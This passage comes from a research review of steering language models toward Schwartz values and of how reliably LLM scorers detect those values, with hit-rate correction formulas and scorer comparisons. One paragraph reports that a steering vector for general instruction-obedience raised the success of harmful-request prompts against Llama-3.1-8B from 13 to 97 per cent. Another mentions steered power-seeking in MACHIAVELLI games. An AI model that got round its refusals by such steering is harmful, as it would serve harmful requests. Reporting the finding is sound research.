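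| Answers without one | 1.74 | 0.98 |

The vector from instructed answers moved the ratings by 44 per cent of the scale's range, but the free answers by only 10 per cent. Part of this gap comes from the design, because Han, Lim and colleagues chose which layer to steer by its effect on PVQ scores. The free answers may also have started closer to the top of their scale. Even so, a large rise in a model's questionnaire score is poor evidence that its writing has changed as much.

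Kim and colleagues found that activation steering gave only limited control over free text. This is consistent with the small increase in free answers, but not with Poole and Jahanbakhsh's results for Llama, where activation steering alone did nearly as well as the target prompt. The three teams used different models, vectors and scorers, so the disagreement doesn't show which method is better in general.

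All the generators in these four studies date from 2025 or earlier, so their hit rates may not hold for models released in 2026. The 2023 study by Fischer and colleagues, *What does ChatGPT return about human values?*, is now mainly of historical interest. Kim and colleagues place it among early work that tested what models know about values more than which values they express.

### Values that are harder to express on request

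Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that self-enhancement values, such as power and achievement, are the hardest to steer towards. They grouped users by their most important value and compared how well the responses fitted each group. These are some of the correlations for Llama:

| User's most important value | No steering | Target prompt | Further training and target prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over people | −.04 | .23 | .41 |
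| Achievement | .11 | .29 | .43 |
| Tradition | .19 | .47 | .59 |
| Caring for people one is close to | .20 | .44 | .57 |
| Protecting nature | .24 | .47 | .61 |

Users who value power over people got the worst fit in every column. The prompt still improved their correlation by .27, about as much as for users who put caring first (.24) or nature first (.23), so their fit was worst because their correlation was lower without the prompt. Users who value achievement gained only .18.

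How hard a value is to express therefore depends on whether we look at the final text or at how much it changed from the model's default. Someone who needs ten convincing texts about power should expect more failures than with benevolence. But researchers testing a steering method need to look at the change, because the final texts alone could lead them to conclude wrongly that the method fails for power when the main obstacle is the model's default.

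Kim and colleagues measured the change and found that it differed between values. Conformity scores barely moved in either direction. Hedonism scores rose when they asked for more of it but fell little when they asked for less. Security scores were usually high already, so they mostly moved down. These are averages over ten models, and a particular model may behave differently.

### Why generators miss the target

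Han and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o can recognise how a value appears on the surface of a text but can't answer as a person who holds it would. They also think it exaggerates whatever the prompt states explicitly, as in the reply that told a lonely person to seek influential circles. GPT-4o also exaggerated political differences. The hedonism scores of its left-wing and right-wing personas differed by 0.74, compared with 0.03 for real left-wing and right-wing people.

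This evidence for stereotyping is indirect, because the political personas rated existing replies rather than writing their own. If stereotypes explain the 71 replies that missed their targets, readers should still be able to recognise the target value in most of them. If they can't, the generator is failing at the more basic task of expressing the value recognisably.

Training for helpfulness may also cause failures. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that models produce caring and cautious advice more easily because it matches how their developers trained them. Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were hard to steer toward rejecting benevolence, which fits this explanation. But a high starting point can be mistaken for an effect of training on steering. If unsteered advice is already very benevolent, an instruction to be benevolent can't change it much, however well the model follows instructions.

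Helpful advice is also often something nearly everyone agrees with, so it can fail the holder criterion even when readers recognise the target value. This may be why Han and colleagues found more correlations after asking for polarising replies.

Text can also drift towards neighbouring values. Han, Lim and colleagues found that the directions for the ten values inside Qwen2.5-7B form clusters that match Schwartz's higher-order groups, so pushing the model towards universalism is likely to also push it towards benevolence. Poole and Jahanbakhsh expect this overlap and treat it as an advantage, because people who hold one value usually hold its neighbours. But the overlap is an error if a researcher needs to tell the two values apart.

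The size of this error is uncertain. In Value Portrait's first trial, 38 replies correlated with some value but not with their target. This suggests widespread drift, but chance alone could give about 28 of 80 replies a correlation with some value. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's human study, readers saw almost no average increase in the other relevant values, although a fall in opposed values could have offset a rise in closely related ones.

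A generator may use the vocabulary of a value without giving advice that follows from it. When Han, Lim and colleagues steered a model towards achievement with the vector from instructed answers, its frequent words included "achievement", "growth" and "goals". When they used the vector from uninstructed answers, the frequent words included "work" and "project". The instructed vector also made the writing slightly more repetitive than the uninstructed one did. This difference became much larger when the researchers removed what the two vectors had in common, with 20% of two-word sequences distinct for the instructed vector and 40% for the uninstructed one.

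Part of the effect of a value instruction has little to do with values. For each of ten values, Han, Lim and colleagues subtracted the uninstructed vector from the instructed one, and the differences pointed in similar directions. When they added the average difference to Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of prompts designed to make it comply with harmful requests rose from 13 to 97 per cent on one standard test. This average difference seems to represent obedience to instructions in general. A model can therefore respond strongly to a value prompt because it is obedient, without being good at expressing the value.

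But the vectors changed behaviour as well as vocabulary. In MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that records unethical choices, Qwen2.5-7B sought power more often when steered towards power and less often when steered towards benevolence.

Telling a model not to name the value doesn't solve the vocabulary problem. Poole and Jahanbakhsh told Llama not to name the user's values, but with the full profile in the prompt it still justified the residency by citing "your strong emphasis on achievement, self-direction, and power resources". A model that obeys can still paraphrase the value's definition, as GPT-4o seems to have done in the reply about influential circles and social standing. One way to detect such text is to delete the sentences that mention the value or paraphrase its definition, then check whether the remaining advice still favours the value.

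## How reliably do scorers recognise the value in a text?

Most of the evidence about steered generators comes from scorers that are also language models. If such a scorer mistakes universalism for benevolence, a generator that followed its instructions will seem to have failed. Recent models usually find roughly the right part of the Schwartz circle but often pick the wrong value within it, and two scorers can give the same texts quite different profiles.

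### Naming the main value

Chetvergov and colleagues tested 21 models on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. For example, a text saying that people have to study and gain knowledge on their own has the reference label self-direction. The researchers gave the models the names of the ten values without definitions and had them rank the three that best fitted each text. One model gave a usable answer for only 57.7 per cent of the texts, so the researchers analysed only the other 20 models.

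The scorers' first choice matched the reference label 68.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. One of their three choices matched it 89.2 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for random guessing. The best model, Google's Gemma-4-26B, matched 85.9 per cent of the labels with its first choice.

When models chose the wrong value, they often ranked the reference value second or third. They did so in 87.5 per cent of mistakes where they chose a neighbour of the reference value on the circle, and in 47.2 per cent of other mistakes. A scorer that reports only its first choice discards this information. Using the four higher-order groups instead of the ten values raised accuracy to 82.0 per cent, but 55.5 per cent of the mistakes among the ten values still crossed from one group to another.

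People also found the task difficult. Twelve annotators labelled the same texts, using definitions and examples of each value. Two people labelled each text, and they chose the same value for 62.4 per cent of the texts, or .58 on an index that corrects for chance. A single person's choice matched the reference label 78.1 per cent of the time, which is better than the average model but worse than Gemma. The reference labels came from other language models, so Gemma's higher score doesn't show that it recognises values better than a person does.

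### Confusions that run in one direction

A simple count of mistakes can mislead, because a model that overuses the label "security" will confuse many values with security, whatever the texts contain. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore compared each model's mistakes with 10,000 shuffled versions of them. Each shuffle kept the number of mistakes on each value's texts and the number of times the model gave each wrong label, but changed which wrong labels went with which texts.

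Suppose a model mislabels 300 texts, 50 of which express universalism, and 60 of its wrong labels are "benevolence". If the wrong labels were spread at random, about 10 of those 50 texts would get the label "benevolence". If 30 do, the model confuses these two values more often than its overall tendency to choose "benevolence" wrongly can explain.

Each of the ten values can be mistaken for any of the other nine, which gives 90 possible confusions. Sixteen were more common than expected from the shuffled data, and eight of those were also consistent across models. The table shows four of the eight, each with the rate of the reverse mistake.

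| Value of the text | Wrong label | Share of texts with this mistake | Share with the opposite mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

The models mistake stimulation for hedonism and hedonism for stimulation, so many of these mistakes cancel out when a researcher counts labels over many texts. Mistakes that go mainly one way skew the counts. Universalism made up 10 per cent of the texts but only 5.8 per cent of the models' first choices. A researcher who used these models to score a generator could easily conclude that it has trouble writing about universalism.

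The researchers read 62 texts that at least half of the models had mislabelled in the same way, to find out what caused the mistakes. In 23 of them, the models had treated concern for everyone as care between individuals. For instance, a demand for equal access to a service can look like a story about charity. In another nine, the models had treated protection as domination and labelled security as power.

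The rate of each confusion varied greatly between models. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80 per cent of the universalism texts as benevolence. Granite-3.3-8B labelled 66 per cent of the stimulation texts as hedonism, while SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71 per cent of the hedonism texts as stimulation. Models from the same family were hardly more alike than models from different families. Researchers therefore need to measure the errors of the scorer they use rather than rely on another model's error rates.

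### Texts and labels chosen by models

Chetvergov and colleagues used ValueLlama, a language model trained to detect values, to label 70,649 texts. GPT-4.1-mini then labelled 43,165 of these texts, with the option of answering that a text expressed no value. The two models agreed on 14,516 of the 43,165, about a third. From the texts they agreed on, the researchers took the 100 highest-scoring for each value, limiting how many could come from one source.

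This procedure favours clear examples, so the models would probably do worse on ordinary text. It also gives an advantage to any model that tends to label text the same way as the two models that proposed the labels.

In an independent check by two human annotators, at least one chose the reference label for 95.0 per cent of the texts, and both did for 61.1 per cent. These figures are almost exactly what we would expect if each annotator missed the label on 21.9 per cent of the texts at random. Most of the human disagreement therefore looks like individual slips, and there is little sign of a large group of texts that everybody finds ambiguous.

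Neither annotator chose the reference label for the remaining 50 texts, but the published averages imply that the models chose it for slightly more than half of them. The models may have learnt the same patterns as ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini. However, random errors by both annotators would also produce about 48 texts where neither chose the reference label, and in that case the label would often be right.

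Bad labels don't seem to explain the confusions. All eight remained when the researchers kept only the 611 texts whose label both people had chosen, and accuracy rose only to 70.6 per cent. Defining the values in the prompt might reduce some of the confusions, but the study used only one prompt, which had no definitions.

### Splitting a text into statements

A single label suits a short remark better than a long answer, which may support one value and reject another. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, propose scoring a text in smaller pieces. Their method, Generative Psychometrics for Values, has four steps:

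1. A language model (GPT-3.5 Turbo in their study) turns each passage into short statements that each express one thing the author cares about and make sense on their own.
2. ValueLlama, which they made by further training Meta's Llama 3 8B, estimates the probability that a statement is relevant to a given value. The method ignores the statement for that value unless the probability is above .5.
3. For a relevant statement, ValueLlama estimates the probabilities that it supports and opposes the value. The score is the first minus the second, so it runs from −1 to +1. A statement whose direction depends on missing context gets no score.
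4. The text's score for the value is the average over the statements that received one.

The first step might produce two statements from the reply that recommends shopping for an injured neighbour because the other neighbours would otherwise disapprove: "A neighbour in need should get practical help" and "It is important to avoid other people's disapproval". If ValueLlama gives the first statement a .90 probability of supporting benevolence and .02 of opposing it, the reply scores +.88 on benevolence. The second statement would give the reply a high conformity score. The method detects both values but separates the advice from its motive, so the reply gets a high benevolence score even though its only reason for helping is fear of disapproval.

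Ye and colleagues tested ValueLlama on 200 questionnaire items about 50 values, all kept out of its training data. It judged relevance correctly for 90.0 per cent of the items and direction for 91.5 per cent, compared with 79.8 and 87.5 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo. But 146 of the 200 items support their value, so a scorer that always answered "supports" would get 73 per cent of the directions right. Questionnaire items are also easier to score than most chatbot replies, because psychologists write each item to express one attribute clearly.

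For the first step, four graduate students with training in psychology checked 88 statements that the model had extracted from 20 blog passages. They judged that 89.7 per cent expressed a value and described the author accurately, and that 87.8 per cent made sense on their own. They also estimated that the model had extracted 93.8 per cent of what it should have. These results are encouraging, but the sample was small and the blogs rarely dealt with controversial subjects.

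Ye and colleagues scored 791 blogs and found that 86.6 per cent of the statement scores had the same direction as the author's average for that value, which they take as evidence of stability. However, about 80 per cent of the scored statements supported a value, so assuming that every author supports every value would produce about 80 per cent agreement.

Ye and colleagues also scored answers from 17 language models. The value scores correlated roughly as the Schwartz circle predicts, whereas nearly all the correlations between questionnaire scores were positive. They suggest that the scores may fit the circle because the scorer, ValueLlama, learnt in training which values go together. If so, the fit may come from the scorer and be weak evidence about the models that wrote the answers.

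In another test, the scores predicted the models' relative safety with 85.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 56.7 per cent for questionnaires. But Ye and colleagues calculated the scores from answers to prompts in the same benchmark that supplied the safety ratings. That gave their method an advantage over the questionnaires, which contained no such prompts.

### Counting value words

An older kind of scorer, which needs less computation, counts words that experts have associated with each value. Ye and colleagues compared their method with one of these, the Personal Values Dictionary, and give an example of its errors. A blogger writes about a teacher's praise and doing well in an exam, which suggests achievement, but the dictionary misses this because the text contains none of its achievement words. The blogger also picks up some money, and the dictionary counts "money" towards power.

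The two methods barely agreed on the 791 blogs. Correlations between their scores for the same value ranged from almost 0 for power and hedonism to .14 for achievement, with an average of about .07. In a sample this size, a correlation has to reach about .07 to differ significantly from zero. Ye and colleagues regard the positive correlations as support for their method because theory predicts that direction. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, the correlations are far too low to show that the two methods measure the same values. It is unclear from the correlations alone which method is wrong, and both could be.

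Word counts are especially risky for checking a generator, because they reward the use of a value's vocabulary whatever the advice.

### Five scorers on the same answers

In STONIC, which compared models' ratings, choices and free answers, Chetvergov and colleagues ran five scorers on the same free answers. The main one applied ValueLlama to statements that another model had extracted from the answers. The second scored the same statements with a classifier based on DeBERTa, a small language model, and trained on arguments that paid workers had labelled with values. The third applied this classifier to each sentence of the answers, and the fourth applied it to each answer as a whole. The fifth was a model trained on the labelled replies in *Value FULCRA*.

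| Scorer | Answers with any value score | Answers with several active values | Highest three values | Lowest two values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueLlama, extracted statements | 53.1% | 26.4% | Benevolence, security, conformity | Universalism, power |
| DeBERTa, extracted statements | 96.3% | 0.3% | Universalism, security, conformity | Power, achievement |
| DeBERTa, single sentences | 97.1% | 1.1% | Security, conformity, benevolence | Achievement, tradition |
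| DeBERTa, whole answer | 97.1% | 12.6% | Security, conformity, benevolence | Tradition, achievement |
| FULCRA | 97.1% | 95.7% | Benevolence, security, self-direction | Stimulation, tradition |

The first two rows use the same extracted statements, yet universalism moves from the bottom two values to first place. A claim that models rarely express universalism would therefore depend on which scorer the researcher chose. But security is among the top three for every scorer, so its high rank is more credible.

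The scoring method affected the results for individual answers more than the averages. ValueLlama and the DeBERTa classifier, applied sentence by sentence, found the same leading value in only 31.3 per cent of answers. Applying the DeBERTa classifier to whole answers instead left the leading value unchanged in 82.2 per cent.

Part of this disagreement is legitimate, because the scorers measure different things. DeBERTa estimates whether a value is present, while ValueLlama also estimates whether the text supports it. ValueLlama found power in 6.8 per cent of the free answers, but support and opposition almost cancelled out, and the average score was −0.0001. A presence score would count all of those answers towards power. Researchers should therefore not average the two kinds of score.

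To see which scorers agreed with people, the researchers had three annotators label 200 answers from nine models. The annotators marked each of ten values as absent, supported, opposed or mentioned without a clear direction. They agreed only moderately on whether a value was present (.415 after correcting for chance). Agreement was higher for the Russian texts (.58), but those annotators had a different task. They picked one value for each text, and two models had already found the texts clear.

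The researchers treated a value as present when at least two annotators found it. The next table compares three of the scorers with this majority. The ranking score is the probability that a value the majority found gets a higher score than one the majority didn't find, so random scoring would give .5.

| Scorer | Answers | Ranking score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FULCRA | 91 | .893 | .806 |
| DeBERTa, extracted statements | 200 | .784 | .629 |
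| ValueLlama, extracted statements | 200 | .585 | .329 |

ValueLlama did only slightly better than chance, although it was STONIC's main scorer and had scored above 90 per cent for direction on questionnaire items. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since its developers didn't train it simply to detect whether a value is present. But the researchers also inspected eight answers in which ValueLlama found no value and DeBERTa found a strong one. All eight contained an explicit statement about a value, so a zero from ValueLlama doesn't show that a value is absent.

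FULCRA's advantage is also less certain than it looks, because its scores were available for only 91 of the 200 answers. It is poorly suited to identifying an answer's main value, because it found several values in nearly every answer and the typical gap between its top two scores was only 0.00024, so tiny changes could reverse their order. The
scorer that best detects benevolence may therefore be bad at judging whether it is the main value.

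None of the five scorers can replace evidence about who agrees with a text. Value Portrait labels each reply by how strongly people's agreement with it correlates with their values. The scorers' ratings of the same replies typically had a correlation of about zero with those labels. The scorers follow the reader criterion and Value Portrait follows the holder criterion, so the near-zero correlation doesn't show that either set of labels is wrong.

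### The right label for the wrong reason

A scorer could agree with human annotators and still not detect the value. Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, argues that a language model may rely on something that usually accompanies a construct rather than the construct itself. For example, a scorer that labels any text about family as benevolence would often agree with people, because many benevolent texts are about family. But it would also apply the label to "Use your family's name to get people to obey you", which expresses power.

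Pita presents no new data, and the evidence he cites concerns constructs other than Schwartz's values. In one study, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao had four models label interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For ten of the 19 labels, the models' mistakes were related to who was speaking and were large enough to create differences between groups that the interviews didn't contain. A classifier trained on the human labels had this problem with only one label, so the task wasn't too hard.

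Shared mistakes can raise the agreement between a model and human raters. Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT and human raters judge romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. ChatGPT's judgements correlated with the raters' at .21 to .35, but both sets of judgements correlated at only about .12 with whether the couple exchanged contact details. ChatGPT and the raters both treated negative wording as a sign of rejection, although it weakly predicted attraction in these conversations.

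Researchers can detect such a shortcut by writing texts in which it gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen did this with models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models relied on words that appeared in both sentences, and when this gave the wrong answer, their accuracy fell below 10 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. To test a value scorer, researchers could write selfish advice about family and kind advice about strangers, or keep the same advice and change only the reason for it.

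Pita proposes a more detailed procedure called grain calibration. The researcher uses the theory behind a construct to divide it into yes-or-no questions, and the model answers each one with a supporting quotation from the text. A statistical rule with visible weights then combines the answers into a label. For benevolence, the three questions might be whether the text recommends helping someone, whether the recipient is close to the person who helps, and whether the reason is the recipient's welfare. For the reply about the injured neighbour, the answers to the first two would be yes and the answer to the third would be no. If the fitted rule gave nearly all its weight to the first question, the scorer would be detecting helpful acts of any kind.

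This makes mistakes easier to locate, but the model may take a shortcut on each small question as well, and quoting a passage doesn't prove that the passage determined the answer. Pita also fits the weights to human labels, so a habit shared by the annotators can influence the rule. He expects a researcher to notice this when the weights conflict with the theory, and leaves a full demonstration to a later paper.

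Running a scorer repeatedly will not reveal whether it relies on a shortcut. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) reports a test in which a Qwen model scored 348 submissions to a European consultation on AI regulation for their concern about safety, rights and explainability. The scores agreed almost perfectly over five runs (above .99), but their correlations with the same respondents' survey answers were .03 for safety, .18 for rights and .10 for explainability.

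The model may still have described the submissions correctly. It measured how prominently a text expressed a concern, while the survey measured how strongly the respondent felt it, and organisations may express themselves differently in public than in a survey. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina therefore recommend first checking whether the two measures refer to the same thing. They then check whether a score agrees more with its own construct than with related ones, whether disagreements follow a pattern, and whether relationships predicted by theory hold across groups.

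The check for patterns matters most when a researcher compares generators. In the consultation, business associations' text scores averaged about 1 point higher than their survey answers on a scale from 0 to 5, while the gap for public authorities was smaller or negative. Similarly, a value scorer might give one generator higher conformity scores because that generator writes more formally. To check for this, the researcher would have people label texts from each generator and compare the scorer's errors across generators, since a good average over all the texts could hide the difference.

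## When generated text misses its target value, is the generator or the scorer at fault?

Suppose a researcher tells a generator to write 1,000 texts that express benevolence, and the scorer finds benevolence in 600 of them. This 60 per cent hit rate could mean that the generator failed 400 times, or that it succeeded nearly every time and the scorer missed the benevolence in many of the texts.

### How a 60 per cent hit rate can arise

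Let e be the share of texts that really carry the target value, as judged by informed readers. Let s be the scorer's detection rate, meaning the share of those texts in which it finds the value. Let f be its false-positive rate, the share of the other texts in which it finds the value anyway. The hit rate h is the sum of the correct detections and the false positives:

h = e × s + (1 − e) × f

| | Weak generator, better scorer | Good generator, weak scorer |
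|---|---|---|
| Texts that carry the target (e) | .70 | .95 |
| Detection rate (s) | .82 | .62 |
| False-positive rate (f) | .09 | .20 |
| Correct detections, e × s | .574 | .589 |
| False positives, (1 − e) × f | .027 | .010 |
| Hit rate (h) | .601 | .599 |
| Share of rejected texts that really lack the value | 68% | 10% |

The last row shows why the difference matters. With the weak generator, a researcher who rewrites the prompt after reading the rejected texts is mostly fixing real failures. With the good generator, nine out of ten rejected texts did carry the target value, so a new prompt that raises the hit rate may only make the texts easier for this scorer to recognise.

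If the researcher knows nothing about how often the scorer detects benevolent texts (s) or wrongly accepts other texts (f), a hit rate of 60 per cent is compatible with any proportion of the generated texts being benevolent (e). All of the texts could be benevolent, with the scorer detecting 60 per cent of them, or none could be, with the scorer wrongly accepting 60 per cent.

### Correcting the hit rate

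A researcher who does know s and f can work backwards. The equation is the same as h = f + e × (s − f), so

e = (h − f) / (s − f)

The corrected rates are (.601 − .09) / .73 = .70 for the weak generator and (.599 − .20) / .42 = .95 for the good one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that judge text.

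The equation also shows that raw hit rates understate differences between generators. If e rises by .10, the hit rate rises by only .073 with the better scorer and .042 with the weak one. The raw rate can also be too high. A generator that succeeds 10 per cent of the time would get a hit rate of 16 per cent from the better scorer, because half of its hits would be false positives.

By the same formula, 9 hits among GPT-4o's 80 targeted replies would be typical if a fifth of the replies had a true correlation of .3 with their target. If the successful replies had a true correlation of .4 instead, they would pass the test 77 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for unrelated replies. The corrected share of successful replies would then be only (.1125 − .02) / (.77 − .02), or 12 per cent.

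### When the correction breaks down

If s equals f, the scorer accepts texts equally often whether or not they carry the value, and the formula divides by zero. If the two rates are merely close, small errors in them have large effects. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate:

variance = [h(1 − h)/n + (1 − e)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + e² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

The researcher estimates s and f from m₁ human-labelled texts with the value and m₀ without it, and n is the number of generated texts. With 1,000 generated texts and 100 labelled texts of each kind, the 95 per cent margin of error is about ±.09 for the weak generator and ±.23 for the good one, so the researcher could not confidently tell the two generators apart.

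The corrected share can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a language model judged whether recommended titles were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, three of the four corrected rates were below zero, because one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labelled items. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such negative results to zero, which keeps them in range, but a reader may mistake the zero for evidence that the true share is zero.

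The rates must also refer to the same unit of text. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that caught about a fifth of the defect patterns in conversations with automated agents. That rate was for patterns, but the correction needed the judge's rate for single turns of conversation, so the corrected figures were only rough illustrations. Likewise, a value scorer's detection rate for short extracted statements is no guide to its rate for whole replies.

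A more serious problem is that s and f can depend on which model wrote the text. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), language models judged whether two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, had answered exam questions correctly. In biology, one judge's s − f was .18 for Gemma's answers and .53 for Qwen's. Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points, but the raw judgements put it 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 21.8 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. With separate error rates for each model, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 35 points ahead. Correcting a value scorer's results with error rates measured on one generator's texts can therefore make a comparison with another generator less accurate.

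### Ten values and two tables

With ten values, a researcher usually makes a table of the target value against the scorer's label. Two other tables lie behind it. The generator table gives the share of texts written for each target that really carry each value. The scorer table gives the share of texts carrying each value that receive each label. If every text has one main value, and the scorer's label depends only on that value, the observed table is their matrix product:

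share of target t labelled w = sum over all values v of (share of target t that carries v) × (share of v labelled w)

Suppose the scorer labels 27 per cent of the texts written to express universalism as benevolence, and 5 per cent of the texts written to express benevolence as universalism. If we consider only these two values, at least three explanations fit both figures exactly.

| Explanation | Universalism requests that produce benevolence | Benevolence requests that produce universalism | Universalism texts labelled benevolence | Benevolence texts labelled universalism |
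|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the generator errs | 27% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Only the scorer errs | 0% | 0% | 27% | 5% |
| Both err | 20% | 0% | 10% | 5% |

In the last row, 20 per cent of the universalism requests produce benevolence texts, and the scorer recognises 95 per cent of those. It also mislabels 10 per cent of the other 80 per cent as benevolence, so it labels 19 + 8 = 27 per cent of all the texts as benevolence. It is also plausible that only the scorer is at fault, since the 20 models tested on Russian texts mislabelled 29.5 per cent of universalism texts as benevolence.

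With all ten values, each table has ten rows, and the shares in each row sum to 1, so there are nine free numbers per row and 90 per table. The researcher wants to know 180 numbers but observes only 90. Generating more texts makes the observed numbers more precise but doesn't add new ones.

The assumption that labels depend only on the value in the text may also fail. A model asked to express universalism may instead write about helping a friend, but mention equality because the prompt did. A scorer that relies on vocabulary would then be more likely to label this text universalism than to give that label to an ordinary text about helping a friend.

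### Using human labels

If people label a sample of texts, the researcher can estimate the scorer table directly and multiply the observed table by the inverse of the scorer table to get the generator table. Lee and colleagues tested the same kind of correction in a simulation with six grades for conference papers. Of 1,000 papers, 250 deserved "weak accept", the simulated judge gave that grade to about 312, and the corrected estimate was about 265. However, the correction raised the standard error from 2.4 to 11.8 papers.

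Ten values require far more labels than one value does. A set of 200 labelled texts has only 20 per value. If a particular confusion between values appears in 2 of those 20, its true rate is probably somewhere between 1 and 32 per cent.

It may be better to have people label the generator's own texts and count the successes. With 200 labels, the margin of error would be about ±.06 for the weak generator and ±.03 for the good one, much smaller than after correction. Lee and colleagues' formulas imply that, when half the texts carry the value and half don't, a scorer must classify at least 85 per cent of each kind correctly before the correction beats a direct count with the same number of labels. When 95 per cent of the texts carry the value, that threshold rises to about 96 per cent. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between chatbot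 replies, was accurate enough, although one was on an easier benchmark. The correction saves labour mainly when a researcher can reuse the labels for several generators, and Fiedler's results show that reusing them is risky.

### Crossing generators with scorers

Without human labels, the researcher can have several scorers label the same texts. All of them should tend to reject texts that really lack the value, while their accidental rejections should fall on different texts. If two scorers had the error rates of the better scorer above and made their mistakes independently, they would both reject the same 27 of every 100 texts from the weak generator. Under the same assumption, two scorers with the weak scorer's error rates would both reject the same 17 of every 100 texts from the good generator. In either case, they would both reject about 16 of the same texts if their decisions were unrelated.

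Two generators and two scorers are enough for an exact solution. For each generator, the researcher records how often both scorers find the value, only one of them does, or only the other does. That gives six numbers for six unknowns: an e for each generator, and an s and an f for each scorer. The solution depends on four assumptions:

- once we know whether a text carries the value, one scorer's mistake tells us nothing about the other's;
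- each scorer has the same error rates for both generators;
- the generators have different success rates;
- each scorer finds the value more often when it is present than when it is absent.

A table of hit rates can show how the generators rank and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but not how often any of them succeeds. However many generators and scorers the table covers, a higher success rate for every generator combined with suitably different error rates for every scorer could produce the same hit rates. To estimate the success rates, the researcher needs the paired labels for each text.

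A third scorer provides 14 observed numbers for eight unknowns, so the researcher can check whether the assumptions fit the data. In principle, the method extends to ten values, with the ten instructions serving as ten generators. But it can identify only what the scorers have in common. To call that "universalism", the researcher has to assume that the scorers mostly apply the right definition of universalism.

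### When the generator and the scorer share a mistake

A generator and a scorer could both misclassify care for friends as universalism. Prompted to express universalism, the generator might write, "Cook for your friend while she's ill, and ring her every evening." The scorer would label this text universalism, but in Schwartz's theory it expresses benevolence, because it concerns the welfare of somebody close. If this happened with every text, the hit rate would be 100 per cent even though none of the texts carried the target value.

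The hit-rate equation still holds, with e equal to 0 and a false-positive rate of 1 for these texts. A researcher who measured the scorer's errors on other texts, about careers and holidays, might have found a detection rate of .95 and a false-positive rate of .05. The corrected share would then be (1 − .05) / (.95 − .05) = 1.06, which the researcher would round down to a perfect score of 1. A second scorer with the same misconception would agree perfectly with the first.

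If one model both generates and scores the text, it can make the same mistake in both roles. Two unrelated models can also share a mistake if both prompts define universalism as "caring about others", so choosing a scorer from another company doesn't always prevent the problem. A shared developer doesn't guarantee a shared bias either. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge came from the same company as one of four generators, and its net bias was −.041 on that generator's items and −.039 on the others. However, checking a title against a catalogue leaves less room for a shared misunderstanding than interpreting a value does.

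Human labels expose the mistake only if people make them independently of the judge. In the same study, the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which could have biased people's labels towards it.

### How EAVIT could create such a loop

*EAVIT* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for identifying Schwartz's values in text. A small model, Llama 2 13B, makes a first estimate, and an OpenAI model decides the uncertain cases. The small model needed more training data than the 5,400 texts in the main human-labelled collection, especially for rare values, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write about 8,000 more. For roughly half of these, they gave it definitions of rare values and asked for texts that appeal to those values.

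To label a new text, EAVIT runs the small model five times. It accepts values that appear in more than 80 per cent of the runs and sends values that appear in 20 to 80 per cent to GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini. So GPT-4o-mini can write the training texts for a value and later decide whether a new text expresses it. If GPT-4o-mini confused care for friends with universalism, the small model could learn the same error from the generated texts, and GPT-4o-mini could then confirm the wrong label. A researcher who used EAVIT to check texts written by GPT-4o-mini would see a high hit rate despite the error.

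Zhu and colleagues tested the system against human labels from outside this loop. On the main collection's test texts, EAVIT with GPT-4o-mini reached an F1 of .66, compared with .57 for the best method that used GPT-4o-mini alone. Adding the generated texts to the small model's training data also improved its results. This is good evidence that the system doesn't generally fall back on the model's own idea of values, but it could still confuse particular values, since training data can help on average while being wrong about one value. The researchers removed near-duplicates and obvious errors, but they report no human check that the generated texts carried their target values.

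In a further experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the answers of 20 real people to ten value questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. GPT-4 then wrote each person's supposed views on 20 topics, and EAVIT recovered the original answers with 78 per cent accuracy. In the other 22 per cent of cases, GPT-4 may have failed to express the value, EAVIT may have failed to detect it, or the survey question may have been at fault. The benevolence question, for example, asks about doing something "for the good of society", which is closer to universalism in Schwartz's theory. If GPT-4 followed that question faithfully, it could write text that expresses universalism, and a correct scorer would record a miss for benevolence.

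Some of the successes may have been easy. One question describes a person who likes to have a good time and "spoil oneself". A simulated person defended television because it was important "to have a good time and spoil myself". Recognising hedonism in that statement takes little more than matching its words to the question's.

### Multiplying the losses from several stages

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes a single figure for the validity that remains after several imperfect stages. His model concerns tests of AI agents, in which one program generates tasks, another simulates users and a third judges the results, but value tests can have the same stages. He writes

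V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ is the overlap between the generated tasks and an ideal set, or one minus the statistical distance between them. V₂ is an intraclass correlation that measures how closely results with simulated users agree with those with real users. V₃ is the agreement between raters, corrected for chance. Values of .70, .80 and .75 would leave at most their product, .42.

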